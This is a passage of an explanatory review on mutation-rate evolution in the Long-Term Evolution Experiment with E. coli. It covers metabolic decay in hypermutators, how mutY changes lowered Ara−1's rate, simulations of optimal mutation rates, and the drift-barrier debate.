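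Selection still protected the genes that the bacteria needed in the flask. Maddamsetti and Grant (2022), in *Discovery of positive and purifying selection in metagenomic time series*, counted mutations in 491 essential genes and compared the total with those in random sets of 491 genes. The essential genes had significantly fewer mutations in all six hypermutable populations. Across the LTEE, 65 genes had no mutations, and 18 of these were essential, compared with about eight expected by chance.

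Maddamsetti (2022), in *Idiosyncratic Purifying Selection on Metabolic Enzymes in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, found that the enzymes under this protection differ between populations. The protection may also take time to become visible. *Population diversity and accelerated mutation drive anaerobic bacterial adaptation* describes a solvent-stressed bacterium in which *mutL* stopped working. Protein-changing mutations were unusually common soon afterwards, but the excess later shrank, as expected if selection was removing harmful ones.

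### Growth on other foods

An earlier study had found that LTEE strains respired less than their ancestor on many foods, which looked like a trade-off between glucose and other foods. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the test and found that respiration had fallen even on glucose, where the bacteria had clearly improved, so they measured growth directly in shaken cultures with one food each. The table counts every combination of an evolved strain and a food on which the ancestor could grow.

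| Strains | Faster than the ancestor | Slower, or no growth | Share faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, generation 20,000 | 118 | 58 | 67% |
| Hypermutators, generation 20,000 | 47 | 41 | 53% |
| Ordinary, generation 50,000 | 80 | 52 | 61% |
| Hypermutators, generation 50,000 | 39 | 115 | 25% |

At generation 20,000 the hypermutators were only slightly worse than the ordinary strains and improved more often than they declined. By generation 50,000 they had declined in three-quarters of cases, while the ordinary strains still improved more often than not.

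This timing is hard to explain by trade-offs. If mutations that help on glucose had caused the losses, most should have come early, when adaptation was fastest, and every population should have become worse at using the same foods. A few losses do fit this pattern, as all the populations lost the ability to use ribose early and many became worse at using maltose. But *The Origins of Specialization* reports that over the first 2,000 generations the LTEE populations gained fitness in other environments more often than they lost it. Hypermutability does not cause immediate losses either. According to *Inactivation of a Mismatch-Repair System Diversifies Genotypic Landscape of Escherichia coli*, hypermutators without *mutS* grew better than normal strains on a range of other foods after a short evolution experiment.

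Two of the seven hypermutable strains from generation 50,000 escaped the general decline. One was from Ara−2, where two lineages have coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. Its lineage feeds partly on material from dead cells, so selection still acts on its ability to use other foods. The other was from Ara−1, which Leiby and Marx suggested was spared because it became hypermutable late. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Ara−3 became hypermutable about 8,500 generations after Ara−1 and did decline. The type of defect may also matter. Unlike Ara−1, Ara−3 lacks mismatch repair and so also acquires many small insertions and deletions, which tend to destroy a gene outright.

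Another prediction was that growth would decline most on foods that need many genes not used for glucose, because those genes offer more targets for damaging mutations. Leiby and Marx used a model of the cell's metabolism to estimate how many base pairs were exposed to such mutations for each food, and found no significant relationship with the size of the decline. The comparison between hypermutators and ordinary strains is good evidence that accumulated mutations caused most of the losses, but it does not predict which foods a given strain will lose the ability to grow well on.

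### The temperature test

A random change to one amino acid often makes a protein less stable, so that it unfolds more easily at higher temperatures. Leiby and Marx reasoned that if the hypermutators had many such proteins, cooling should partly restore their function. They grew the strains at 30 °C as well as the LTEE's usual 37 °C and compared them with the ancestor at each temperature.

By generation 50,000, the hypermutators did better relative to the ancestor at 30 °C in 98 cases and worse in 37 cases. The ordinary strains showed no such pattern, with 56 better and 57 worse. The clearest results came from foods on which a strain had stopped growing at 37 °C. Cooling restored growth in 35 of 61 such cases for hypermutators (57%) and in 6 of 23 for ordinary strains (26%).

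Hypermutators from generation 20,000 did not differ from ordinary strains in heat sensitivity, although their repair genes had already been broken for thousands of generations. The later sensitivity must therefore come from something that built up afterwards, not from the repair defect itself. Destabilised proteins are a plausible cause, but nobody measured protein stability. In the 26 cases where cooling did not help, the genes may have been damaged in a way that a lower temperature could not fix, for instance by a deletion.

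Competitions in the LTEE's own medium do not reveal any of this damage. Ara−4 and Ara+3 were among the three fittest populations on glucose at generation 50,000, but also among those that had become worse on nearly every other food. Couce and colleagues therefore advise biotechnologists against using hypermutators to improve strains faster, unless the strains will work under very constant and precisely controlled conditions.

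Bacteria can also develop hidden weaknesses without hypermutability. In *The evolution of robustness and fragility during long-term bacterial adaptation*, Chihoub and colleagues found that adapting to one environment can itself make bacteria more fragile in new ones.

### An unused ability that survived

*E. coli* can grow with or without oxygen, but the LTEE's flasks always contain oxygen. Grant, Maddamsetti and Lenski, in *Maintenance of Metabolic Plasticity Despite Relaxed Selection in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, tested whether the bacteria had lost the ability to live without it. They compared 345 genes that are more active without oxygen with 227 that are more active with it. At generation 50,000, the hypermutable strains had 836 mutations in the first group and 333 in the second, a significant difference after adjusting for gene length. The ordinary strains had the reverse pattern,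 with 21 and 38 mutations, probably because mutations in the genes used with oxygen were often beneficial.

The hypermutators did not become worse at growing without oxygen, contrary to this expectation. Of 31 strains from generations 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000, 23 were fitter than the ancestor in flasks without oxygen, and there was no consistent difference between hypermutable and ordinary populations. Grant and colleagues think that growth with oxygen and growth without it share so many genes that selection for one protected the other. Faster uptake of glucose, for example, helps in both cases. The cells may also ferment some of their glucose even when oxygen is present, in which case the ability to ferment would still be under selection.

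The evidence is incomplete because only three of the nine populations that the researchers could test at generation 50,000 were hypermutable. The untested ones include Ara−2 and Ara−3, which had lost the ability to grow on many foods. The test flasks contained glucose and probably allowed only fermentation, so the ability to respire without oxygen may have decayed without the tests detecting it. Still, whether an unused ability survives seems to depend on how many of its genes the cell needs for something else.

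### Hypermutators in the mouse gut

Mutation rates much higher than those in the LTEE can do surprisingly little harm. In *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria* (2020), Ramiro, Durão and colleagues put two marked strains of *E. coli* into each of four mice, after an antibiotic had cleared out the mice's own *E. coli*, and followed them for 190 days, or about 3,600 generations. In one mouse, cells with mutation rates up to about 1,000 times normal had appeared by day 136 and lived alongside cells with normal rates until the experiment ended, more than 1,000 generations later. The 13 hypermutable cells sequenced had between 164 and 658 mutations each, compared with four or five in the normal ones.

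The cause was a mutation in *dnaQ*, the gene for the proofreading part of DNA polymerase. On its own, this mutation left cells unable to grow with only one sugar as food, and in the gut they reached only about a hundredth of the normal density. A second mutation, in the part of the polymerase that copies DNA, restored normal growth without lowering the mutation rate. Much of the initial harm therefore came from the polymerase working badly, not from the mutations it produced. The same may be true of the *mutL*–*dnaQ* strains that adapted poorly in other experiments.

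To explain how the hypermutators survived, Ramiro and colleagues simulated populations with about one mutation per genome per generation. If each harmful mutation reduced fitness by 0.1% to 1%, as laboratory estimates suggest, the hypermutators soon lost. They persisted if the reduction was 0.01% or less. Even 0.01% looks too high if every mutation is harmful. The formula for a mutator's delayed disadvantage gives 9.5% after 1,000 generations, and normal cells would have taken over well before then. If each mutation reduced fitness by 0.001%, the disadvantage would be only 1%. The researchers independently obtained the 0.001% figure from patterns of genetic variation in human gut bacteria. They also think that selection in the gut favours whichever type is rare, which would help the two kinds of cell to coexist.

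A direct experiment supported the view that accumulated mutations do little harm. The researchers regrew hypermutable bacteria from single cells four times, and each line gained about 100 mutations. They then competed the lines with their hypermutable ancestor. The same mutations did much less harm in mice than in rich broth, with fitness declining about 10 times less in one line and 4 times less in the other.

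The gut results concern the ongoing burden of hypermutation, and they come from a single mouse, whose *E. coli* population was about a tenth the size of those in the other three mice. They don't show what the hypermutators could no longer do outside the gut.

### Recovery in simulated bacteria

A lineage might also adapt to its own high mutation rate. Rutten, Hogeweg and Beslon (2019), in *Adapting the engine to the fuel*, studied this in Aevol, a program that simulates bacteria whose genomes can grow, shrink and rearrange. They evolved ten populations for 300,000 generations in a constant environment. From each they started ten populations with 100 times the point mutation rate and ten controls, and compared them 90,000 generations later.

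All 100 hypermutable populations lost fitness at first, but most began to recover within a few thousand generations. By the end, 62 lineages were fitter than they had been when their mutation rate rose, and 25 of those were also fitter than the average control from the same starting population. None of the ten that descended from the fittest starting population recovered completely.

The essential part of the genomes shrank by about 6%, which left fewer places where a mutation could do harm. The non-essential part grew by 86%, which made large rearrangements more frequent. As a result, fewer offspring were slightly worse than their parents and more were much worse. This can help a lineage, because slightly harmful mutations escape selection and accumulate, whereas badly damaged cells leave no descendants. But it also lowered the average fitness of the whole population, which kept falling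 even while the lineage that left descendants improved.

The simulated bacteria differ greatly from *E. coli*. Their genomes had about 8,000 base pairs, and at the raised mutation rate each offspring received about 0.8 new point mutations, roughly 16 times as many as in an LTEE hypermutator. Each individual also competed only with its neighbours, which favours lineages that produce many badly damaged offspring.

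Real LTEE strains show little sign of the same reorganisation. Couce et al. found that the share of harmful mutations changed little over 50,000 generations, and the populations without mismatch repair have tended to lose DNA, whereas the simulated genomes grew. The recovery also applies only to fitness in the environment where the bacteria evolved, so a lineage that regains its growth rate by shedding essential DNA does not thereby regain abilities that were not under selection there.

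## Why did some mutation rates fall again?

A lower mutation rate always benefits a hypermutator because fewer of its offspring carry harmful mutations. In the LTEE, though, this benefit is at most about 1% of a lineage's growth rate, and for tens of thousands of generations other mutations offered larger gains. As those gains shrank, lineages with an antimutator (an inherited change that lowers the mutation rate) began to outcompete others. The mutation rate fell in four of the six hypermutable populations, and researchers disagree about a fifth. Only Ara−2 returned to near the ancestral rate.

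### How Ara−1 halved its rate

The best-studied case is Ara−1, which Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues (2013) described in *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population reflect tension between adaptation and genetic load*. The population's *mutT* defect raised its point mutation rate about 150-fold. Two lineages then independently acquired changes in another repair gene, *mutY*, and each change lowered the rate by 40–60%. Both lineages therefore remained hypermutable, at roughly 60 to 90 times the ancestral rate. In the whole-population samples that Maddamsetti and Grant studied, a *mutY* change that swaps a single amino acid first appears around generation 28,750, and one that puts a stop signal partway through the gene appears around 32,250.

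Although MutY is a repair protein, damage to its gene can lower the mutation rate in cells that already lack MutT. MutY removes an A that sits opposite a damaged G. In a normal cell, the G was usually damaged after it became part of the DNA, so its partner should be a C and MutY is right to remove the A. In a cell without MutT, many Gs are damaged while they are still loose building blocks, and the polymerase then puts them opposite an A that belongs there. If MutY removes that A, another polymerase can fill the gap with a C, which completes the mutation. Without MutY, the A stays, and its strand produces a correct pair at the next copying.

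Losing MutY only partly offsets a *mutT* defect, because the strand with the damaged G can still produce a mutation. The loss also causes mutations of its own, turning G–C pairs into T–A pairs. Maddamsetti and Grant found that these became more common late in the experiment in Ara−1, Ara+6 and Ara−3. Ara−3 has broken mismatch repair but a working *mutT* gene, so its *mutY* deletion, which appears around generation 48,250, had no *mutT* defect to offset and probably raised the mutation rate.

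### Dating the changes

To find out when the rate rose and fell, Wielgoss and colleagues sequenced 22 cells from frozen samples of different ages, worked out how they were related, and used synonymous mutations as a clock. By their 2011 estimate, a lineage mutating at the ancestral rate gains one synonymous mutation about every 12,000 generations. At 150 times that rate, it gains one about every 80 generations, so the change is easy to see.

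If a hypermutable cell from generation 26,000 has 50 synonymous mutations and a descendant from generation 30,000 has 100, the lineage gained 50 mutations in 4,000 generations, a new rate of one per 80 generations. At that rate, the first 50 also took 4,000 generations to accumulate, so the mutation rate must have risen around generation 22,000. A count of 50 varies by about seven through chance alone, which makes the date uncertain by about 600 generations. If another descendant had gained only 25 mutations in the same period, its branch would have been mutating at half the rate. A real analysis must also account for *mutT* defects producing almost only one kind of point mutation, which is synonymous at fewer sites.

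Wiser, one of the paper's authors, wrote that the hypermutators became established between generations 20,000 and 24,000, and that the two slower-mutating lineages arose between 25,000 and 33,000 and survived to at least 40,000. Maddamsetti and Grant first detected the *mutT* mutation later, at generation 26,250. The dates probably differ because a family tree estimates when a lineage arose, while sequencing a mixed sample detects a mutation only once enough cells carry it.

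The repeated changes in *mutY* are some evidence that selection favoured them. Over 5,000 generations, a lineage mutating at 150 times the ancestral rate gains about 300 point mutations in a genome of 4.6 million base pairs. The probability that at least one falls in *mutY*, which is about 1,000 base pairs long, is around 7%. The probability that this happens in two given lineages by chance alone is below 1 in 200.

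### Why the fall came late

Harmful mutations reduce fitness in proportion to the rate at which they arise, so halving the mutation rate cuts the fitness loss from about 1% to about 0.5%. In a post for The Long-Term Evolution Experiment, Lenski argues that selection can lower the mutation rate effectively once this gain is about as large as the advantages other mutations still offer.

The fitness curve for the average population shows when that might happen. At generation 2,500, about when the first hypermutators were spreading, the average population took roughly 140 generations to gain 0.5% in fitness. By generation 30,000, the same gain took about 1,600 generations. Wiser reports that the calculated benefit of the lower mutation rate was similar to that of typical beneficial mutations at that time.

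A beneficial mutation takes about ln(*Ns*)/*s* generations to spread, where *N* is the population size and *s* is the mutation's advantage. With 33 million cells, that is about 290 generations for a 5% advantage and 2,400 for a 0.5% advantage. Early sweeps in the LTEE came about 500 generations apart, so an early antimutator with a 0.5% advantage would have met several while it was still rare. Each would have wiped it out unless the winner came from its own lineage. The benefit of a lower mutation rate also builds up gradually, as the harm from a higher one does.

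A shortage of antimutators is unlikely to explain the delay. Wiser points out that a raised mutation rate is hard to reverse because there are more ways to damage DNA repair than to mend it. In a *mutT* hypermutator, however, damage to *mutY* also lowers the mutation rate. At Ara−1's raised rate, a point mutation falls somewhere in *mutY* in about 1 in 75,000 cells per generation, or several hundred cells in a population of 33 million. Many of these mutations would leave the protein intact, and a mutant with a 0.5% advantage has only about a 1% chance of surviving its first generations. But new mutants keep arising.

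Ara+6 supports this explanation because it has the same kind of defect as Ara−1 but a different history. Its *mutT* mutation appeared around generation 4,750, more than 20,000 generations before the one in Ara−1. Yet its first *mutY* change in Maddamsetti and Grant's list dates from generation 31,750, between the two *mutY* changes in Ara−1. If a lineage simply needed a certain time to find an antimutator, Ara+6 should have acquired one much earlier than Ara−1. Instead, both populations acquired *mutY* changes at about the stage when other improvements had become small. With only two populations, the match could still be a coincidence.

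The 0.5% figure is calculated from the mutation rate. An ordinary competition assay would be unlikely to confirm it, because the difference is too small to detect reliably. A *mutY* change could also have spread by hitchhiking with a beneficial mutation, as the *mutT* defect did.

### Why it came in steps

Lenski's post also explains why a lineage that halves its mutation rate may do better than one that returns to the ancestral rate. If the hypermutable rate is 100 times the ancestral rate, a full return removes about twice as much of the fitness disadvantage as halving does. But the lineage that halves its rate still produces 50 times as many beneficial mutations as one at the ancestral rate. The table compares the two, assuming the same population size as before and a total fitness disadvantage of 1% from hypermutability.

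| | Half the hypermutable rate | Ancestral rate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth saved | 0.5% | About 1% |
| Generations to take over if no other sweep interferes | About 2,400 | About 1,300 |
| Chance of producing the next winner when at 50% of the population | 33% | 1% |

The last row of the table matters most while sweeps are still common. A lineage that returned to the ancestral mutation rate would then be much less likely than the hypermutators around it to produce the next sweep. Halving the hypermutable rate leaves a lineage with a much smaller disadvantage, so it has more time to benefit from carrying slightly fewer harmful mutations.

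This also explains how Ara−1 could raise its mutation rate and begin lowering it again within a few thousand generations. When the *mutT* mutants were competing with normal cells, each was about 150 times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next lineage to take over. Once nearly every cell was hypermutable, a *mutY* mutant competed against cells that were only about twice as likely as it was to do so.

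Further steps should be slower. Halving the rate again would raise fitness by only 0.25%, and a mutation with that advantage needs about 4,500 generations to spread. The next halving would raise it by 0.125% and take about 8,500. Three successive halvings would therefore take more than 15,000 generations even without interruption, and would leave the population with more than ten times the ancestral rate. As long as useful mutations keep appearing, a hypermutable population that lowers its rate in this way may remain hypermutable for a very long time.

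### The other populations

In Ara−2, by contrast, Maddamsetti and Grant found that the rates of both point mutations and small insertions and deletions returned to ancestral or near-ancestral levels when the *mutL* repeat slipped back to its working length.

The difference probably depends on which mutations were available. A single slippage mutation restores *mutL* completely, so full revertants kept arising, and they had increased in frequency before. By the time the restored version became fixed, around generation 42,250, the average population needed about 4,500 generations to gain 1% in fitness, so a 1% advantage was large. Regaining mismatch repair gives an advantage of somewhat more than 1%, because small insertions and deletions become rarer too.

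In Ara+6, the average rate of small insertions and deletions dropped because the rare *mutS* branch, present since about generation 1,250, had died out by generation 20,000. This part of the fall did not require any lineage to lower its own rate. The branch is easy to follow in the sequences because its cells also carried distinctive changes in the repair genes *uvrA* and *uvrB*.

The branch lasted more than 18,000 generations, longer than its fitness disadvantage alone would allow. If it began as 5% of a population of 33 million cells and lost 1% per generation relative to its competitors, it would have disappeared after about 1,400 generations. Its competitors had their own *mutT* defect from generation 4,750, which must have reduced this disadvantage, but by then the branch had already survived for 3,500 generations. It must have acquired beneficial mutations of its own, or lived partly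 on something that the majority did not use.

Ara+6 also shows a clear fall in point mutations, and its later *mutY* changes are the obvious candidates for the cause. Ara+3 shows a clear late fall too, but Maddamsetti and Grant did not know which mutation, if any, caused it. The table summarises the evidence for all six populations.

| Population | Original defect | Later change | Fall in point mutation rate |
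|---|---|---|---|
| Ara−1 | *mutT* | Two *mutY* changes in separate lineages, from about generation 28,750 | 40–60% |
| Ara−2 | *mutL* | Repeat restored, fixed at about 42,250 | To near the ancestral rate |
| Ara+3 | *mutS* | Unknown | Clear |
| Ara+6 | *mutT* | *mutY* changes from about 31,750 | Clear |
| Ara−4 | *mutL* | None identified | Disputed |
| Ara−3 | *mutS* | *mutY* deletion at about 48,250 | None clear |

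The disagreement about Ara−4 comes from two ways of counting mutations. Tenaillon and colleagues sequenced individual cells and reported that mutations later accumulated more slowly in all four populations that had become hypermutable early, including Ara−4. Maddamsetti and Grant plotted the total number of mutations detected in whole-population samples and saw the curve flatten in the other three populations but not in Ara−4.

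Individual genomes show how many mutations a line of descent has gained, but two cells per time point are a small sample. Whole-population samples include mutations from every branch that becomes common enough to detect, so the total can keep climbing at nearly the same pace even if one branch mutates less often. The same problem arises in Ara−1, where Maddamsetti and Grant called the bend in the curve subtle, although the family tree implies that the mutation rate fell by about half. Ara−4 may therefore have had a modest fall that is visible only in the individual genomes. Fluctuation tests on early and late cells from that population would check this more directly.

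### Falling rates in other experiments

Mutation rates have fallen much faster in other hypermutable bacteria, though the reasons may differ. In *Normal Mutation Rate Variants Arise in a Mutator (Mut S) Escherichia coli* (2013), Turrientes, Baquero and colleagues studied a strain from the urine of a hospital patient in Madrid. The strain lacked eight base pairs of *mutS* and had about 35 times the normal mutation rate. They transferred 1/100 of the culture to fresh rich broth every day for 180 days and tested three colonies every few days. They counted the 180 days as about 1,500 generations, though the LTEE's method would give about 1,200.

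From the 53rd transfer onwards, some colonies had mutation rates close to normal. The researchers measured three of these more carefully, from transfers 72, 129 and 151, and found rates 18, 27 and 65 times lower than the founding strain's. The low-rate cells still had the *mutS* deletion, so something else in their genomes had compensated for it. They grew faster than the founding strain but did not replace the hypermutators, which were still present at the end of the experiment.

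Turrientes and colleagues think the lower mutation rate was a side effect of the cells adapting to a permanently oxygen-rich environment, which included better protection against the reactive forms of oxygen that damage DNA. They argued that harmful mutations reduce fitness too little to matter over such a short time. In their hypothetical example, a mutator that produces a lethal mutation in 1 in 1,000 cells would lose only 0.1% of its fitness.

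That illustration leaves out milder mutations, which account for much of the fitness loss in the LTEE, but the conclusion still looks right for this experiment. On Lenski's assumptions, a strain with 35 times the normal mutation rate loses only about 0.35% of its growth to harmful mutations. A variant that started as a single cell would need an advantage of about 4% or 5% to become common enough within 53 transfers that testing three colonies per sample would be likely to reveal it. The low-rate variant must therefore have had some other advantage, unless low-rate cells were already present in the first culture.

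*Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress*, a study of *E. coli* under ethanol, provides a closer parallel to the LTEE. Mutation rates fell quickly when the researchers stopped raising the ethanol concentration. They sequenced the mismatch repair genes before and after the drop and found that none of the original defects had reversed, so mutations elsewhere had probably lowered the rate. They attribute the evolution of the mutation rate to cell death. While the stress keeps increasing, cells need new mutations to survive it, but once it is constant, new mutations help less. In the LTEE the environment has never changed, and the benefit of new mutations has declined only because the bacteria have already found many of the best ones.

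Hypermutators seem to acquire antimutator mutations easily because many genes affect the mutation rate. Sprouffske and colleagues listed 96 such genes in *E. coli*. Synonymous mutations were no more common in them than elsewhere, so these genes did not mutate more readily than others. They still acquired many mutations that change or cut short a protein because together they are a large target. This may be why the fastest mutators in Sprouffske and colleagues' experiment and the *mutL*-deficient ones in Ho and colleagues' 900-day experiment evolved lower mutation rates.

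### When does an antimutator win?

In Lenski's argument, the fitness a hypermutator loses to harmful mutations depends only on how often they arise. Couce and Tenaillon (2019), in *Mutation bias and GC content shape antimutator invasions*, argue that it also depends on how harmful they are. The usual rule is that harmful mutations reduce a population's growth by about *U*, the rate at which they arise, but this holds only if each mutation reduces fitness by more than *U*. Couce and Tenaillon's values give a *U* of 0.06 for a strain with 300 times the normal mutation rate. Estimates of the average harm of a mutation in bacteria are lower, from about 0.0015 to 0.03, so the rule may fail.

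Selection favors an antimutator less strongly when mutations are mild, because the growth difference between it and a mutator takes longer to appear. If each mutation slows growth by 3%, nearly all of the difference appears within 100 generations. If each slows it by 0.1%, only about 39% has appeared after 500 generations.

Couce and Tenaillon simulated a mutator population with transfers like those in the LTEE, already well adapted to a constant environment. They introduced one antimutator, a cell with the normal mutation rate, and followed its descendants until they took over or died out. They repeated this with mutators at 30 to 1,000 times the normal rate and with harmful mutations of different severity. The antimutators spread faster when the mutator's rate was higher, as expected, and also when the harmful mutations were more severe.

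They then varied how harmful the mutator's mutations were, from a quarter to four times as harmful as a normal cell's. This could change the antimutator's advantage tenfold, with the largest effect when the mutation rate was high and each mutation was mild. In some cases a stronger mutator resisted an antimutator better than a weaker mutator did, because its mutations did less damage. Changing the population size or adding lethal mutations usually made little difference.

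Such differences in harm are plausible because different repair defects cause different kinds of mutation. A *mutT* defect produces transversions, which are on average more harmful than the transitions that dominate when mismatch repair fails, because a larger share of them change a protein. Couce and Tenaillon also found that the harm a given defect does varies between species with the proportion of G and C in their DNA.

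If transversions are also worse in the flasks of the LTEE, *mutT* hypermutators should lose their high rates more readily than the others. Both *mutT* populations evolved lower rates, compared with two clear cases among the four populations with broken mismatch repair. This fits the prediction, but six populations are too few to test it, and mutations in *mutY* can easily lower the rate in *mutT* hypermutators, whatever their other mutations do to proteins. The simulations also differ from the LTEE in an important way, because their antimutators return to the normal rate in a single step, in a population that has little left to gain from new mutations, whereas Ara−1 was still improving when it halved its rate.

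## Does natural selection set mutation rates for the long run?

Natural selection probably does not set mutation rates for the long run, except in unusual conditions. It acts on a mutation rate only through the harm and benefit its carriers have already experienced, so a gain thousands of generations in the future has no effect.

Biologists disagree about whether natural selection sets mutation rates for the long run. Sniegowski and Gerrish regard a high mutation rate as a by-product of hitchhiking. Michael Lynch argues that selection pushes mutation rates down until the benefit of lowering them further is too small to overcome chance. Other researchers think that high or adjustable rates can be adaptations, which selection favours because they help a lineage to evolve.

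The by-product view accounts well for the rises in mutation rate in the LTEE, but it does much less to explain why ordinary cells mutate so rarely.

### What stops mutation rates from falling to zero?

Raynes and colleagues trace the problem to a paper by the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should always favour a lower rate, yet every organism mutates. One possible answer is that accurate copying costs time and energy. Lynch's answer is the drift barrier. Selection can separate two variants only if the difference in their growth outweighs the accidents that decide which individuals leave descendants. According to Lynch, the smallest advantage that selection can act on is about

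1 / (2*N*ₑ)

where *N*ₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would be equally strong. With an *N*ₑ of 10,000, this threshold is 0.005%. Once any further improvement in accuracy is worth less than that, the mutation rate stops falling.

The theory also predicts that selection against mutators is much weaker in sexual species than in asexual ones. In an asexual population, a mutator's fitness eventually falls by Δ*U*, the rate at which it produces extra harmful mutations. In a sexual population, recombination soon removes most of those mutations from the mutator's descendants, so its fitness falls by only about 2*s*Δ*U*, where *s* is the fraction by which each mutation reduces fitness. If *s* is 1%, the reduction is 50 times smaller than in an asexual population.

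Comparisons between species are the best evidence for the drift barrier. Lynch (2016) notes that all organisms make fewer than one base-pair change per 10 million sites per generation, and that some species have rates more than 1,000 times lower. Most species therefore copy their DNA less accurately than biochemistry allows. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* cites data showing that harmful mutation rates fall as effective population size rises. Giant duckweed, a tiny floating plant, fits this pattern. *Low genetic variation is associated with low mutation rate* reports that it has a low mutation rate and an effective size of about 980,000, among the largest for a multicellular species. But the researchers calculated that size from genetic diversity and the mutation rate, and a lower rate automatically gives a larger size, so part of the correlation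 may come from the calculation itself.

Lynch also uses these comparisons to argue against the adaptive view, whose defenders have to explain why microbes mutate 100 to 1,000 times less per site than vertebrates. They could reply that small populations need a higher rate to get the same supply of mutations, but they would still have to show how selection favors a higher rate in sexual species, where recombination hinders hitchhiking.

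The LTEE is poorly suited to testing the drift barrier. On Lenski's assumptions, an ordinary cell produces harmful mutations at a rate of about 0.0001 per generation, so a variant that halved this rate would have an advantage of 0.005%. That is more than 3,000 times the threshold below which drift overrides selection in a population of 33 million. Selection should favour the variant, but it would need about 150,000 generations to take over, nearly twice as long as the experiment has run, and any sweep by another lineage before then would wipe it out.

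The same figures suggest that the simple formula is incomplete. If population size alone set the limit, a population as large as the LTEE's could reach a mutation rate thousands of times lower than the ancestor's. The ancestor's rate may be higher because wild populations have a much smaller effective size, because selective sweeps interrupt the decline, or because further accuracy has disadvantages. *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems* likewise treats population size as one constraint among several. There have always been far fewer humans than bacteria, yet the human germline has one of the lowest mutation rates per cell division, although the human rate per generation is high.

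### The optimal mutation rate

If selection tuned mutation rates for the long run, populations should settle near the rate at which they adapt fastest. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) tested this with Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each population had 3,600 programs of 100 instructions each. A program ran faster for each logical operation it evolved to perform, so it could make more copies of itself.

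The researchers first held the mutation rate constant, testing 15 rates between 0.00001 and 10 mutations per genome per generation. After about 15,000 generations, a rate of about 4.6 gave the highest fitness. At that rate, roughly one offspring in 100 is an exact copy of its parent. But before generation 50 the lowest rate gave the highest fitness, and between generations 50 and 230 a rate of 2.2 did.

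They then let the mutation rate evolve along with everything else.

| Mutation rate | Final fitness relative to the ancestor (power of 10) |
|---|---|
| Fixed at the optimum, 4.6 | 14.5 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 10 | 4.6 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 0.001 | 1.2 |

Mutation rates that started above the optimum fell far below it. Populations that started below the optimum evolved higher rates briefly, but these remained less than a hundredth of the optimum. Clune and colleagues changed the ancestor, the environment and the way mutation rates themselves mutated, and the rates were too low every time.

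Direct competition shows why. When the researchers mixed programs that mutated at the optimal rate with otherwise identical ones that did not mutate at all, the non-mutating programs took over in all 50 runs within 40 generations. They could never improve again, but they had already eliminated their competitors.

The outcome depended on the fitness landscape, a map of possible genomes in which height stands for fitness. In a simplified version of Avida where each step towards a better genome improved fitness, populations evolved close to the optimal mutation rate. The researchers then added valleys, so that a program had to pass through worse versions to reach a better one. Wider valleys raised the optimal rate but lowered the rate that evolved, because populations waited longer for the next improvement while harmful mutations continued to occur.

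Even then, the higher rate usually won a single contest. In one set of 250 competitions, programs with a quarter of the optimal rate displaced the optimal ones within 300 generations in only 24, and lost in 149. But the simulated environment changed every 300 generations, and the higher rate could lose again after each change. If it had a 10% chance of losing in each of 50 such periods, it would have less than a 1% chance of surviving them all. This estimate is rough because the competitors started in equal numbers, while a new mutant starts alone.

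The LTEE is probably closer to the smooth landscape, because its bacteria kept acquiring single mutations that were immediately beneficial. It still shows the same kind of mismatch. The three hypermutable populations that researchers could test were the fittest at generation 60,000, so a higher mutation rate had been beneficial over that time, yet six populations never acquired one.

### When a higher rate wins

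The best evidence that a mutation rate can be adaptive comes from bacteria that can still adapt a lot. *Optimization of DNA polymerase mutation rates during bacterial evolution* (2010) describes a competition among 66 strains of *E. coli* with different versions of DNA polymerase I. The strains grew about equally well, but their mutation rates ranged from 1,000 times below normal to 1,000 times above. After 350 generations in six replicate cultures and two environments, the researchers found only strains with rates 10 to 47 times normal.

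This apparent optimum is for 350 generations, less than two months of LTEE transfers. In separate competitions between one mutator and the normal strain, the normal strain sometimes won. The researchers concluded that mutators succeed because they are more likely to acquire a beneficial mutation, as the by-product view also predicts. They also started with mutators already present, whereas in the LTEE a mutator has to arise and survive while rare.

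In *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress*, Swings, Michiels and colleagues came closer to observing mutation rates adjust. They grew 20 lines of *E. coli* from a normal ancestor for about two years, adding another 0.5% ethanol each time a line adapted. If a line died out, they restarted it from a frozen sample. Eight lines came to tolerate 7% ethanol or more, and all eight had mutation rates above the ancestor's. The other 12 kept dying out and never tolerated more than 6%, and all had mutation rates below the ancestor's.

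The split is too clean to be chance, but mutators could be both a cause and a result of greater adaptation, because lines that adapted further also had more selective sweeps on which mutators could hitchhike. Separate tests support a causal role for mutators. In 5% ethanol, strains with 2 to 70 times the normal mutation rate started growing sooner than either the normal strain or the strain with the highest mutation rate.

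Mutation rates fell just as quickly. The researchers kept a hypermutable line adapted to 7% ethanol at that concentration for 150 generations. Its mutation rate dropped almost to the ancestral level, and a smaller share of its cells died. When they then deleted *mutS*, more cells died and the unaltered strain quickly outcompeted the altered one.

Mutators spread along with the mutations that kept their lineages alive, and cells with lower mutation rates replaced them once most new mutations were lethal. The result resembles regulation because the ethanol stress rose in steps, each of which made new mutations useful again. Calling it "tuning" is misleading, because no cell measured the ethanol and chose a rate.

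A mechanism that switched mutation rates could do better. *Phenotype switching of the mutation rate facilitates adaptive evolution* simulated cells that moved between a high and a low rate without any genetic change. Adaptation was fastest when the high-rate state was common and long-lasting enough that it often stayed with the beneficial mutations it had produced. The simulations show that such a switch would be useful, but not that selection would produce one.

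### Selection for the ability to evolve

Selection can favour a lineage because of how it later evolves, which biologists call second-order selection. The clearest LTEE example does not involve mutation rate. In *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues thawed four clones from a sample of Ara−1 frozen at generation 500, long before that population became hypermutable. Two clones came from the lineage that later took over, and they were significantly less fit than the other two, which came from lineages that later died out.

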